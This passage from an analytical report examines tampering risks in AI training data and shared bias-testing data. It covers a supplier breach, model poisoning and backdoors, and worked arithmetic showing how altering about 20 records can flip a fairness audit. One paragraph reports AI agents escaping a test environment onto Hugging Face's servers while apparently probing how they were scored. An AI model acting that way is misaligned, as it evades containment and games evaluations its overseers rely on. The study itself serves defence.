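2. The developers of LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects applications to AI models, ran Trivy as part of their release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the scanner had access to the passwords for publishing new versions.
3. On 24 March, the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes.
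4. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them, including Mercor's.

Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The criminal gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' claims. The thieves may also have obtained AI companies' instructions for choosing and labelling data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

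All of these reports concern theft. Mercor has confirmed that the breach compromised sensitive personal data, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, and Mercor offered affected people 24 months of credit monitoring. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports that anyone changed a label or added an example to a dataset.

Mercor's customers would need to respond differently to a leak than to tampering. A customer whose data leaked may have lost trade secrets, but it can still train on the data. If someone altered the data, the customer would have to find the changes and perhaps retrain its models. A stolen password can allow both, since an account that can read a database can often write to it too. To rule out tampering, a supplier would have to compare its datasets with copies made before the breach or check a reliable log of every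 change. Leaked labelling instructions could also help a later attacker write false entries that look normal.

Mercor (2026) announced in June that its investigation was complete. By July, it was discussing new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value the previous October. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Attackers got into LiteLLM's release process again in October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time the malicious version stole passwords and also loaded tools for running commands remotely. An intruder could use these tools to change files on the affected computer as well as copy them.

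A break-in at a dataset repository could affect many more buyers than one at a single vendor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers, as described in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident shows that a site many companies get data from can be broken into, though access to its servers isn't evidence that the agents changed any datasets.

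### Illegal images that LAION-5B's users missed

In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University found suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset released in March 2022. Developers had used parts of it to train well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Nobody had attacked the dataset, and the images came from the ordinary web. The case is still useful evidence about how well companies inspect data, because there had been no public warning on this scale in the 21 months since the dataset's release.

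Thiel could look for matches with child-protection organisations' digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but no such fingerprints exist for planted captions or triggers. The links that LAION later removed made up fewer than one in two million of the dataset's links. The successful attacks on a copy of LAION-400M, described earlier, replaced about one image in 400,000.

The comparison may make users look more careless than they were. Most companies had good reasons not to search as Thiel did, because few organisations have access to the fingerprints and opening a suspected image can be a crime. The case is better evidence that a popular dataset can go without a thorough inspection than that an inspection would fail. A buyer may assume that earlier users checked a dataset when those users had made the same assumption.

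### What the small number of confirmed cases implies

If poisoning is as cheap as the experiments suggest, the lack of a confirmed case of serious damage to a commercial model needs an explanation. One possibility is that attacks happen and nobody hears of them. Suppose attackers have poisoned A models, the victim notices with probability d, and a victim who notices makes it public with probability p. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is

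P(no public cases) = (1 − d × p)ᴬ

Nobody knows what share of poisoning attacks victims notice or make public. If victims noticed 5% of attacks and published 10% of those, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no public cases after 100 attacks, and less than a 1% chance after 1,000. Under these assumptions, the absence of public cases is weak evidence against a few dozen attacks but good evidence against thousands.

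Both probabilities seem low, because a successful backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use and companies have little incentive to announce that they sold a sabotaged model. Theft is much easier to learn about. Lapsus$ published samples of what it said it had stolen from Mercor, and US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Changing "suitable" to "unsuitable" in a hiring dataset leaks nobody's data, so it might never lead to such a notice.

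The other possibility is that poisoning a real model is harder, or less worthwhile, than the experiments suggest. An attacker on the open web doesn't know which pages a company will keep or what later training will remove, and may wait many months to find out whether the attack worked. A backdoor also works only if someone supplies the trigger once the model is in use. By contrast, an attacker can sell stolen data immediately, or change a chatbot's answers within a day by publishing false web pages. People who want money or publicity therefore have easier options, and those behind these cases mostly chose them.

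Members of Poison Fountain and r/poisonai want attention and would presumably publicize any damage they did to a model, so secrecy is also a poor explanation for their lack of results. The best-known success so far is a search summary that DuckDuckGo soon corrected. This is some evidence that crude, public campaigns do little harm, although models trained on text from 2026 may not all have been released yet.

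Carlini and colleagues looked for malicious buyers of expired domains and found none. This is more informative than news reports because they were actively searching for attacks. It is evidence against widespread use of one cheap method up to 2022. Their search didn't cover dishonest vendors, bribed labellers or intruders with a supplier's passwords, who can choose what to change and need to alter far less of the web. The public cases offer very little evidence either way about those attackers.

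## Proposals for shared data to test AI systems for bias

Third-party data can mislead a company even if no model trains on it, because companies also use such data to test finished models. Testing for bias requires demographic data such as age, sex and ethnicity, and many companies hold little of it. Governments, researchers and companies have therefore proposed shared datasets that firms could use to check whether their systems treat groups unequally. If someone altered the records in one of these datasets, every firm that used it could get wrong test results.

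### Why companies lack demographic data

Suppose the hiring company's model recommends 40% of applicants for interview. That figure doesn't show whether it recommends men and women equally often. To find out, the company has to know each applicant's sex and calculate

selection-rate ratio = (group's rate of favourable decisions) ÷ (most favoured group's rate)

If the model recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. The test is still needed when applicants' sex is hidden from the model, because other details in an application can reveal it.

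In *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) examined why companies lack demographic data. It found that routine collection was uncommon outside recruitment. A hiring company is therefore more likely than most to have this data, but the applications it buys from a broker may still lack it.

Privacy law restricts how companies can use demographic data, but some companies misunderstand the restrictions. UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation but not age or sex. An exception can let companies use several of these types without consent to monitor equal treatment. Some companies nevertheless told the CDEI they worried that the law forbade collecting demographic data at all. Others assumed that the public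 would object.

The CDEI's surveys suggest that public objections to sharing demographic data depend on who asks for it. In 2022, 65% of respondents said they would be comfortable giving it to the government to check whether services were fair, and they were most reluctant to give it to big technology and social media companies. In separate research, 77% were not concerned about sharing it when applying for a job. But people who agree in a survey may not provide the data when asked, and those who have experienced discrimination may be the least willing, which would leave the least data on the groups most at risk. Some people also give wrong answers, by accident or on purpose, and small firms may lack staff who know how to collect such data well.

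A company can instead guess people's traits from data it already has, such as names and postcodes. Airbnb had a research partner judge guests' perceived race from first names and photographs, which made sense because hosts who discriminate react to the same impressions. But such guesses tend to be less accurate for minorities. One comparison of three tools that guess gender found that all three failed on Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet. Only 36% of the public were fairly comfortable with such guessing.

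Some tests need no personal records. The charity Citizens Advice requested car insurance quotes for 649 invented customers with different names and postcodes. Names made no significant difference within a postcode, but quotes were higher in areas with large black or South Asian populations. Crime, accident rates and deprivation didn't explain the gap. A recruiter could likewise submit invented applications to its own model. This would show how the model treats those applications, but not how often it rejects real applicants from each group.

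### Who contributes, changes and sees the records

The table compares the main data-sharing designs. Most proposals don't specify who may change a record, so the third column generally lists whoever holds the data.

| Design | Who contributes records | Who can change them | Who sees individual records | What a company gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediary that supplies data | Users of the company's service | The intermediary | The intermediary, and sometimes the company | Data for its own bias test |
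| Intermediary that runs the test | Users, plus the company's records of its decisions | The intermediary, and the company for its own records | The intermediary | A test result |
| Personal data store | Each user | That user | Anyone the user allows | Data for its own bias test |
| Public repository | Organisations that donate datasets | Donors and the repository's managers | Anyone | Data for training or testing |
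| Consented test set | Paid volunteers | The publisher | Anyone who accepts the licence | Accuracy figures for each group |
| Synthetic data | Firms whose real records shape the artificial ones | Whoever generates or distributes the data | Users see only artificial records | Data for training or testing |
| New York pooled audit | Employers, sometimes through the software vendor | Employers and the vendor, before the audit | The auditor, and the vendor if it collects the data | Published ratios that satisfy the law for a year |

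### Intermediaries that hold data for many firms

The first three rows are the CDEI's versions of a data intermediary, an organisation that holds or manages data on behalf of others and controls who may use it. In the simplest version, someone applying for a loan would see an optional link to the intermediary's website, where they would enter their details or allow it to reuse details they had given before. The intermediary would then share the data with the lender, perhaps only as totals for groups of customers, or let the lender run its analysis on the intermediary's computers.

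If the intermediary also runs the bias test, the lender doesn't need the demographic data but must give the intermediary its records of who got a loan. The closest working example the CDEI gives is NIST's testing of face recognition software. Meta has split the work among several outside custodians, who run calculations on records without names and return encrypted results. In another version, customers keep their own demographic data in an account and can share it from there.

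In 2023 the CDEI knew of no intermediary in the UK that offered a service for companies to test their AI systems for bias. It blamed weak incentives. Companies test for bias mainly for legal and ethical reasons, so it was unclear whether enough of them would pay. An intermediary also has to win the trust of the people whose data it wants. The CDEI called for pilot projects and planned to explore the idea in a public competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

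Its surveys only modestly support the idea that people would trust an intermediary more. 65% were comfortable giving their data to a third party that would help organisations check for fairness, the same share as for the government. That is lower than the 77% who were unconcerned about giving it to an employer, although the questions differed. People preferred a consumer rights organisation as the intermediary and liked a large technology company least. An intermediary might therefore help a social media company more than it would help a recruiter.

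### Public collections and consented recordings

In *Generating Trustworthy Data* (2018), Chowdhury and Vollmer proposed a public collection of datasets, with notes on each one's context and possible sources of bias. Unlike an intermediary, which restricts access, a public collection would give everyone the same data. Chowdhury and Vollmer were responding to failures such as face recognition software that was 99% accurate for white men and 65% accurate for black women. In one benchmark for recognising gender, 86% of the people were light-skinned, so a good overall score could hide poor results for everyone else.

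The proposal was a set of slides appealing for data, funding and data scientists, and it did not specify how the repository would vet datasets. The hardest problem is that bias depends on context, as Chowdhury and Vollmer acknowledged. CVs that fairly represent applicants for nursing jobs may be a poor test of software that selects engineers.

Meta took a narrower approach with Casual Conversations v2, which it released in 2023. It paid 5,567 people in seven countries to record themselves talking, and they agreed to let the 26,467 videos be used to assess the fairness of AI. Participants gave their own age, gender and disability status, while trained annotators labelled apparent skin tone. A company can run its speech or face recognition software on the videos and compare error rates between groups.

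This design avoids many of the problems with consent and guesswork, but the videos can't test a model that reads job applications. Paid volunteers may differ from a company's real customers. Developers can also obtain the videos in advance and could tune a system to do well on them, which is harder when a custodian such as NIST keeps the test images private.

### Synthetic records for a whole industry

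Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. In 2023 the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set up the Synthetic Data Expert Group, with 21 members, to study the use of such data in finance. *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), the group's report, explains one way to make it, using card payments as an example. A program picks a field at random, such as the amount, and draws a value from the real distribution, say £2,000. It then draws a type of shop from those where people spend £2,000, and continues in this way until the record is complete. Finally, it discards any record that is identical to a real one.

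Banks could exchange such records without exchanging their customers' details, but the group's examples of sharing concern fraud, money laundering and pandemic response. Its example about bias concerns unrepresentative data rather than unequal treatment of groups. A lender knows whether accepted applicants repaid their loans but not whether rejected ones would have, so a model trained on its records learns from an unrepresentative sample. The lender can add estimated outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Researchers have tested this method by hiding the outcomes of some accepted applicants and comparing the estimates with the actual outcomes.

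Using synthetic records to compare demographic groups extends this work but has a serious weakness. The FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group wrote that "one cannot create information from nothing". If the real data contains 20 disabled applicants, a program can generate 20,000 artificial ones, but they will reflect the experience of the same 20 people. The larger sample would make the test look much more precise than it is.

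The group closed in August 2025 with its second report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services*. The report offers nine principles for managing synthetic data, including fairness, accountability for outside suppliers, and continuous monitoring. Neither of the group's reports is FCA policy. In the FCA's earlier consultation, 31% of respondents wanted it to produce guidelines, standards or a governance framework.

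### New York City's pooled audits of hiring software

New York City has gone further than these proposals by writing pooled data into its rules. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law that bars employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For software that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group's scores that are above the median.

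Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a bias audit must normally use records from real use of the software, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the software. This stops an employer that has used the software from withholding unfavorable records and relying on other employers' results. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use other test data.

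*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets no requirements for that test data, though the published summary must explain the data's source. It forbids auditors to use guessed demographic traits, which is stricter than the CDEI's position. It also confirms that the law requires no particular response to a bad result, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the audit law, although it may be breaking laws against discrimination.

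Pooling data helps because ratios for small groups are unstable. The city's worked example combines several employers' records and covers more than 2,500 applicants, but only 17 are Native American women. The software selected seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data.

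But pooling can hide discrimination by one employer. Suppose ten employers each contribute records on 100 men and 100 women. At nine of them the software selects 50 men and 50 women, and at the tenth it selects 50 men and 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.94 in the pooled data, but 0.4 at the tenth employer. The rules don't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. An auditor could calculate a separate ratio for each employer, but the rules don't require that either.

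The worked example also contains a mistake. In the table by race and ethnicity, the software selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants. In the table that also divides applicants by sex, it selected 172 of 395. Applicants who didn't state their sex can't explain the difference, because the first table has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. The figures for the other six groups match across the two tables. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 with the first pair of figures and 0.84 with the second.

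The example is invented and the mistake is presumably innocent, but it shows why it is useful that employers must publish the counts: anyone can check whether they add up. This check would miss a change made to individual records before the audit, because all the tables would then agree with one another.

Few employers had reason to fear enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law in its early years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state comptroller's audit that found the city's enforcement ineffective, and predicts stricter scrutiny. The city agency has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the agency contacts them.

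### The case for sharing

The strongest practical argument for shared data is that it could help small firms test for bias. An employer that hires 30 people a year may never have enough applicants from each group to test its software. Pooled records could make a usable test possible, and an intermediary could take on legal and technical work that the employer couldn't afford. The CDEI compares this with online payments, where small shops meet the industry's security standards by using a shared platform.

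Shared data can also make results comparable. If two vendors test their software on different applicants, a difference in their ratios may come from the applicants rather than the software. Testing both products on the same applicants rules this out. New York's pooled audits don't, because each audit uses records from a different product's customers.

A single custodian could afford better checks than dozens of small firms. For example, it could notice that one employer's records look different from everyone else's. Yet the CDEI preferred several intermediaries to one service holding large amounts of sensitive data. Several intermediaries would also limit how many tests one bad dataset could spoil, but each would have less money for checking its records.

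### The EU's limits on sharing sensitive data

EU law now lets more companies use sensitive data to look for bias, but makes it difficult to pool that data. The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. The European Commission proposed a wider rule in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that companies should still use such data only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

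The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Its new Article 4a extends the permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. The use must still be "strictly necessary", and a company must first establish that synthetic, anonymised or other data wouldn't be enough. It must also control and document access, replace names with codes or use similar protections, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

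The most important condition for sharing is that other parties must not receive or access the data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists "limits on onward sharing" among the safeguards, but the regulation's wording is closer to a ban. An employer relying on Article 4a apparently couldn't send applicants' ethnicity to a shared pool of the kind New York allows. It is less clear whether a contractor that works only on the employer's instructions would count as another party.

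This doesn't rule out every shared design in the EU. The condition covers special categories such as ethnicity and health, so it doesn't apply to age or sex, although ordinary privacy law still does. Explicit consent under the EU's general data protection law might also support an intermediary or a set of volunteer recordings. The duty to consider synthetic and anonymised data first favours designs that share no real records.

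Article 4a permits companies to look for bias but doesn't require them to. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, including checks for bias, but the same regulation postponed them. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and similar uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Demand for shared testing data may therefore grow slowly.

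### Altered data is largely missing from the proposals

The proposals pay far more attention to theft and misuse of demographic data than to tampering. The CDEI discusses how cyberattacks could lead to theft, and how misuse could lead to identity theft, discrimination or damaged reputations. The closest it comes to discussing deliberate corruption is mentioning users who misreport their own traits. It suggests that intermediaries adopt ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard that covers unauthorised changes, but it doesn't discuss how such changes would affect a bias test.

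Chowdhury and Vollmer wanted to investigate datasets for bias, but their slides don't mention tampering. The nine principles from the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group include data security but don't mention deliberate alteration. The group's first report recommends checking "fidelity", or how closely artificial records resemble the real ones, but artificial records that closely resembled altered ones would pass this check. New York requires an independent auditor, but its data rules don't require anyone to compare the records with those originally stored in employers' systems. The safeguards in Article 4a mainly concern who can see the data.

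The emphasis on privacy makes sense because a leak can harm people directly, and people are unlikely to contribute data to a pool they expect to leak. Some privacy measures also protect against tampering. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could change a record, and an access log can help identify who changed one.

Other privacy measures make altered data harder to find. A company that receives only a test result can't inspect the records behind it. An auditor who has codes instead of names can't ask applicants whether their details are right. An EU company that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a bias, as Article 4a requires, can't rerun the test if it later learns that someone changed the records.

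## Experiments on corrupting fairness, in training data and in tests

The designers of shared test data have paid little attention to tampering, but researchers have studied attacks on fairness since 2020. Most of their experiments poison a model's training data, though a few manipulate the test instead.

### Making a model unfair to one group

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) started this line of research in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained models on COMPAS, a public dataset on 6,167 offenders in Florida that includes whether police rearrested each person within two years. They then added records designed to make the model favour one group over another. The more they added, the more unfair the model became, while its accuracy fell more modestly. The attack also worked when the attacker had no access to the model or its training data and had to design the records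 using a substitute. In that case, accuracy dropped sharply once the poison passed about 20%, which a developer could easily notice. An ordinary attack on accuracy had far less effect on fairness.

A stranger would find it hard to add 10,000 records to the hiring company's 50,000 applications, but a dishonest broker could do it. Poisoned records of this kind, like false medical claims, probably have to outweigh the honest ones, which would explain why their effect grows with their share of the data.

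The abstract of *Adversarial Bias*, by Chan and Tong (2025), describes a stealthier attack, in which a "small fraction" of crafted records makes a model unfair while preserving its general performance. The paper's main results are less alarming than the abstract suggests.

Its theoretical result concerns naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier that treats each detail about a person as separate evidence. For each possible outcome, it calculates

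score(outcome) = P(outcome) × P(group | outcome) × P(detail 1 | outcome) × P(detail 2 | outcome) × …

and picks the outcome with the higher score. The attacker adds records in which every member of one group gets the favourable outcome and every member of the other group gets the unfavourable one. P(outcome) stops mattering because the attacker adds enough of each kind to balance the two outcomes. The personal details also stop mattering, because in the added records they are unrelated to the outcome. What remains is P(group | outcome), which favours one group more and more as the poison accumulates. Chan and Tong prove that with enough poison the classifier will decide by group alone. The proof sets no limit on how much poison that takes, and it covers only naive Bayes.

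They then tested a more efficient version of the attack on COMPAS and two other public datasets, on German credit and drug use, with gender as the protected trait. In the main comparison, they added one poisoned record for every clean one. The table shows the percentage-point changes in accuracy and in the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

| Model | German credit: gap | German credit: accuracy | Drug use: gap | Drug use: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
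| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | +27.3 | −41.0 | +77.6 | −40.5 | +77.6 | −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +78.2 | −23.5 | +78.7 | −24.4 | +76.8 | −28.1 |
| Decision tree | +63.7 | −21.5 | +57.5 | −20.5 | +77.5 | −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +15.2 | −18.5 | +67.2 | −24.9 | +11.4 | −4.4 |

The attack clearly made the models unfair, but they stayed accurate in only one of the twelve cases, the one where unfairness increased least. Chan and Tong also tried smaller amounts of poison, and at most of these amounts their attack increased unfairness more than earlier attacks did.

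An attacker usually can't make a model extremely unfair and keep it accurate. In Chan and Tong's COMPAS training data, a model that decided by gender alone would be right about 51% of the time. Moderate unfairness reduces accuracy much less. If a model selects 50% of men, lowering the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.85 to 0.75 means rejecting another 5% of all the women. With equal numbers of men and women, those rejections could reduce accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. A company could also miss a much larger drop in accuracy if it tested the model on part of the same poisoned dataset.

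### Changing a test result with 20 records

Shared bias-testing data can fail in three ways. Someone can alter the records so that unfair models pass or fair ones fail. A company can use flawed records to correct or choose a model, which builds those flaws into the model. And firms that know the test can learn to pass it without treating anyone more fairly.

When a fairness test result is just below the pass mark, an attacker can turn it into a pass by altering a small share of the records. Suppose a shared dataset contains applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the hiring company's model selects 500 of the men and 380 of the women. The selection-rate ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, which fails a threshold of 0.8. If an attacker replaces 20 of the rejected women's applications (1% of the dataset) with stronger ones that the model accepts, the model selects 400 women, the ratio rises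 to 0.80, and the company passes.

The women's selection rate has risen by two percentage points. With 1,000 women, the standard error of that rate (the typical size of a chance difference) is √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 points, so nobody could tell from the result alone whether tampering or chance caused the rise. The men's rate also varies by chance. In a fresh sample of honest applicants, the ratio would reach 0.80 about one time in six.

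The number of replacements needed is

k = n × p × (0.8 − r)

where n is the number of people in the disadvantaged group, p is the selection rate of the most favoured group and r is the true ratio. In a dataset ten times larger, the attacker would have to replace 200 applications. The shift would still be two points, but it would now be about four standard errors. Size therefore makes tampering easier to see, as long as someone has an honest figure to compare it with. For small groups, a single record can be enough, as with the Native American women in New York's worked example.

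The altered dataset need not contain any false records. Deleting 50 of the rejected women's applications has the same effect as replacing 20, since 380 out of 950 is also 40%. Checking every remaining application against the original would reveal no errors.

The same arithmetic can make an acceptable model fail. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) presents two early attacks on fairness and suggests that someone might want to make a government agency's model appear unfair to discredit it. A competitor might have a similar motive. The paper considers poisoned training data, but altering the test would be easier because the attacker wouldn't have to change the model.

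### When the tested firm chooses the records

The people who supply the data for a bias test often have the clearest reason to alter the test. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a firm that knows its model is unfair and must give an auditor a sample of its records, from which the auditor calculates the ratio. A regulator with access to the firm's full data can then check whether the sample is representative.

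The researchers trained a model on each of seven public datasets and searched for the fairest-looking sample that could pass seven statistical checks against the full data. They took the best result from up to 100 random samples at each target ratio and assumed that the firm knew which checks the regulator would run. The last two columns show the highest ratio that any method of manipulation reached without being detected.

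| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% of the records | Sample of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (second dataset) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

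The firm could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of these had true ratios of almost 0.7, so the sample needed only a small distortion. The third, on bank fraud, had a true ratio of 0.35, but only about 1% of its records had the relevant outcome. A sample of 2,000 records would contain about 20 such cases, and moving a few of them changes the ratio greatly. On the other four datasets, the checks kept the firm well below 0.8.

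Larger samples left less room for manipulation in every dataset. Lafargue and colleagues therefore advise auditors to require large samples, run several different checks and, where possible, not let the firm choose the records. They assume that the regulator can compare the sample with the firm's true records. A firm could defeat that comparison by altering its own database before the audit. New York's rules for pooled audits don't require such a comparison.

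### Test data that changes the model

Companies usually run a bias test in order to act on the result. If the hiring company's model scores 0.76, the company may retrain it on the shared records, or test several versions on them and keep the fairest. Either way, the records influence the finished model much as training data would, even though they are called test data.

If someone tampers with the test records to raise the measured fairness ratio from 0.76 to 0.80, the company sees no problem and leaves the bias in place. Lowering a fair model's measured ratio may instead lead the company to correct a bias that doesn't exist and create a real one in the other direction. In both cases, retesting the model on the same records will wrongly indicate that it is fair.

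A shared demographic dataset may also give an attacker more influence per record than ordinary training data does. One percent of the 2,000 test records is only 20 records, compared with 500 for the hiring company's purchased applications. Training methods designed to produce fair models don't necessarily remove the danger. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents three attacks that can damage both accuracy and fairness. Chan and Tong tested only ordinary models and left models with fairness corrections to future work.

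Using the data only to choose between finished models is safer than training on it. Altered records can lead the company to pick the worst of its candidates, but they can't teach any model a new behaviour. Still, a widely used test can affect many such choices. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) calls BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the standard way to evaluate fairness in language models. Researchers have used it to judge several ways of making models safer and to compare fine-tuning methods. An error in BBQ could therefore affect how developers train models that have never seen its questions.

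### Passing a fairness test with one example

A typical BBQ question mentions a man and a woman, gives no information about their jobs and asks which of them is the secretary. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model that picks the woman has relied on a stereotype.

Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, raised scores on this test with a single question. They tried two methods on pretrained models that had not received the developer's later training. In one, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on that question alone. In the other, they left the model unchanged and put the question and its answer at the start of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of BBQ questions each model answered correctly. The last column shows the developer's finished chat model.

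| Model | Pretrained only | Trained on one question | One question in the prompt | Developer's chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9 | 87.8 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.0 | 96.4 | 68.6 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 76.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 97.8 | 54.8 | 45.3 |

These figures all use the same question. The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 on seven other questions, one at a time. The best of the eight questions brought the model to 92.9%, and the average was 91.8%.

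The largest gains are probably the least informative. Guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so a model that scores 0% or 6% must be failing for some reason other than prejudice, such as not giving its answer in the required form. One example can teach it that form. Qwen 2.5 is better evidence because it already answered most questions correctly. Adding a question to the prompt raised its score by 19 points without changing what the model had learned in training.

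Deng and colleagues traced the improvement to the reasoning that the models write before they answer. One example was enough to make a model look for missing evidence and decline to choose, whichever social group the question was about. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), which studies unanswerable questions in general, similarly found that training the model Qwen3-4B on one unanswerable question worked better than a single pass through 1,125 training questions.

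A model that declines to guess may stereotype people less in conversation, but this doesn't help much in hiring, where the model has a full application and has to recommend someone. The hiring company therefore can't infer much about its selection-rate ratio from a high BBQ score. A test that uses real applications is harder to pass with a general rule, although a vendor could still tune its model to applications it had seen in advance.

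### One shared dataset or many separate ones

One corrupted dataset would mislead every firm that shares it, but a single custodian can afford better protection than ten small firms can.

Suppose ten firms use separate test data and each firm's data has a 5% chance of being corrupt, while a custodian could get the risk for a shared dataset down to 1%. Sharing would cut the average number of firms misled from 0.5 to 0.1. But if the separate risks are independent, it would also raise the chance that all ten firms are misled at once from about one in ten trillion to one in a hundred.

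So the choice depends partly on how much worse it is for many firms to fail together. In hiring, it could be a lot worse, because an applicant whom one employer's software treats unfairly can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer's software passed the same corrupted test. Separate datasets also make corruption easier to notice, because one odd result stands out from the others. When all firms use the same records, their results agree, and this looks like confirmation even if the records are corrupted.

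The invented numbers may understate the risk on both sides. Ten firms that buy from the same broker don't have independent risks. A dataset used to decide whether a whole industry passes is a more attractive target than any one firm's records, so a custodian may have to work hard just to keep the risk at 1%.

The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, shows how an unintentional flaw in a shared dataset can mislead fairness researchers. It remains popular because few public datasets include race and gender. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. As the textbook chapter *Datasets* explains, almost everyone in the data who is black or female earned less than that, so their incomes are unusually easy to predict. A standard model is about 85% accurate overall, 91% for black people and nearly 93% for women. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so researchers who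 rely on Adult may all draw the same wrong conclusion. The experiments in this field depend on a handful of datasets. Lafargue and colleagues used Adult, and Mehrabi and colleagues used the same three datasets as Chan and Tong.

### Hidden tests and NIST's work on face recognition

Keeping a test secret is the obvious way to stop firms from tuning their software to it. NIST has done this with face recognition for years. Its scientist Patrick Grother told Route Fifty in 2018 that testing on images developers haven't seen "reduces the opportunities to cheat" (*How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*).

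Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not share. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test photographs or contact any server. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. In its main tests, NIST also accepts only one submission every four months from each developer, partly to slow down tuning. Developers can learn something about even a secret test each time they see a score and try again. The Netflix Prize, a film-prediction contest that began in 2006, received 44,014 submissions in nearly three years. Netflix used half of its secret ratings for the public leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner.

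NIST has found large differences in face recognition errors between demographic groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positives, in which the software confuses two different people, were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in some groups as in others. The rate of false negatives, in which it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

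NIST publishes these results under the developer's name and doesn't reduce them to a single pass mark, which removes some of the reward for tampering. In the hiring example, replacing 20 records was worthwhile only because it pushed the ratio over a threshold. Few people would care about the difference between 0.76 and 0.80 if the report also showed the margin of error.

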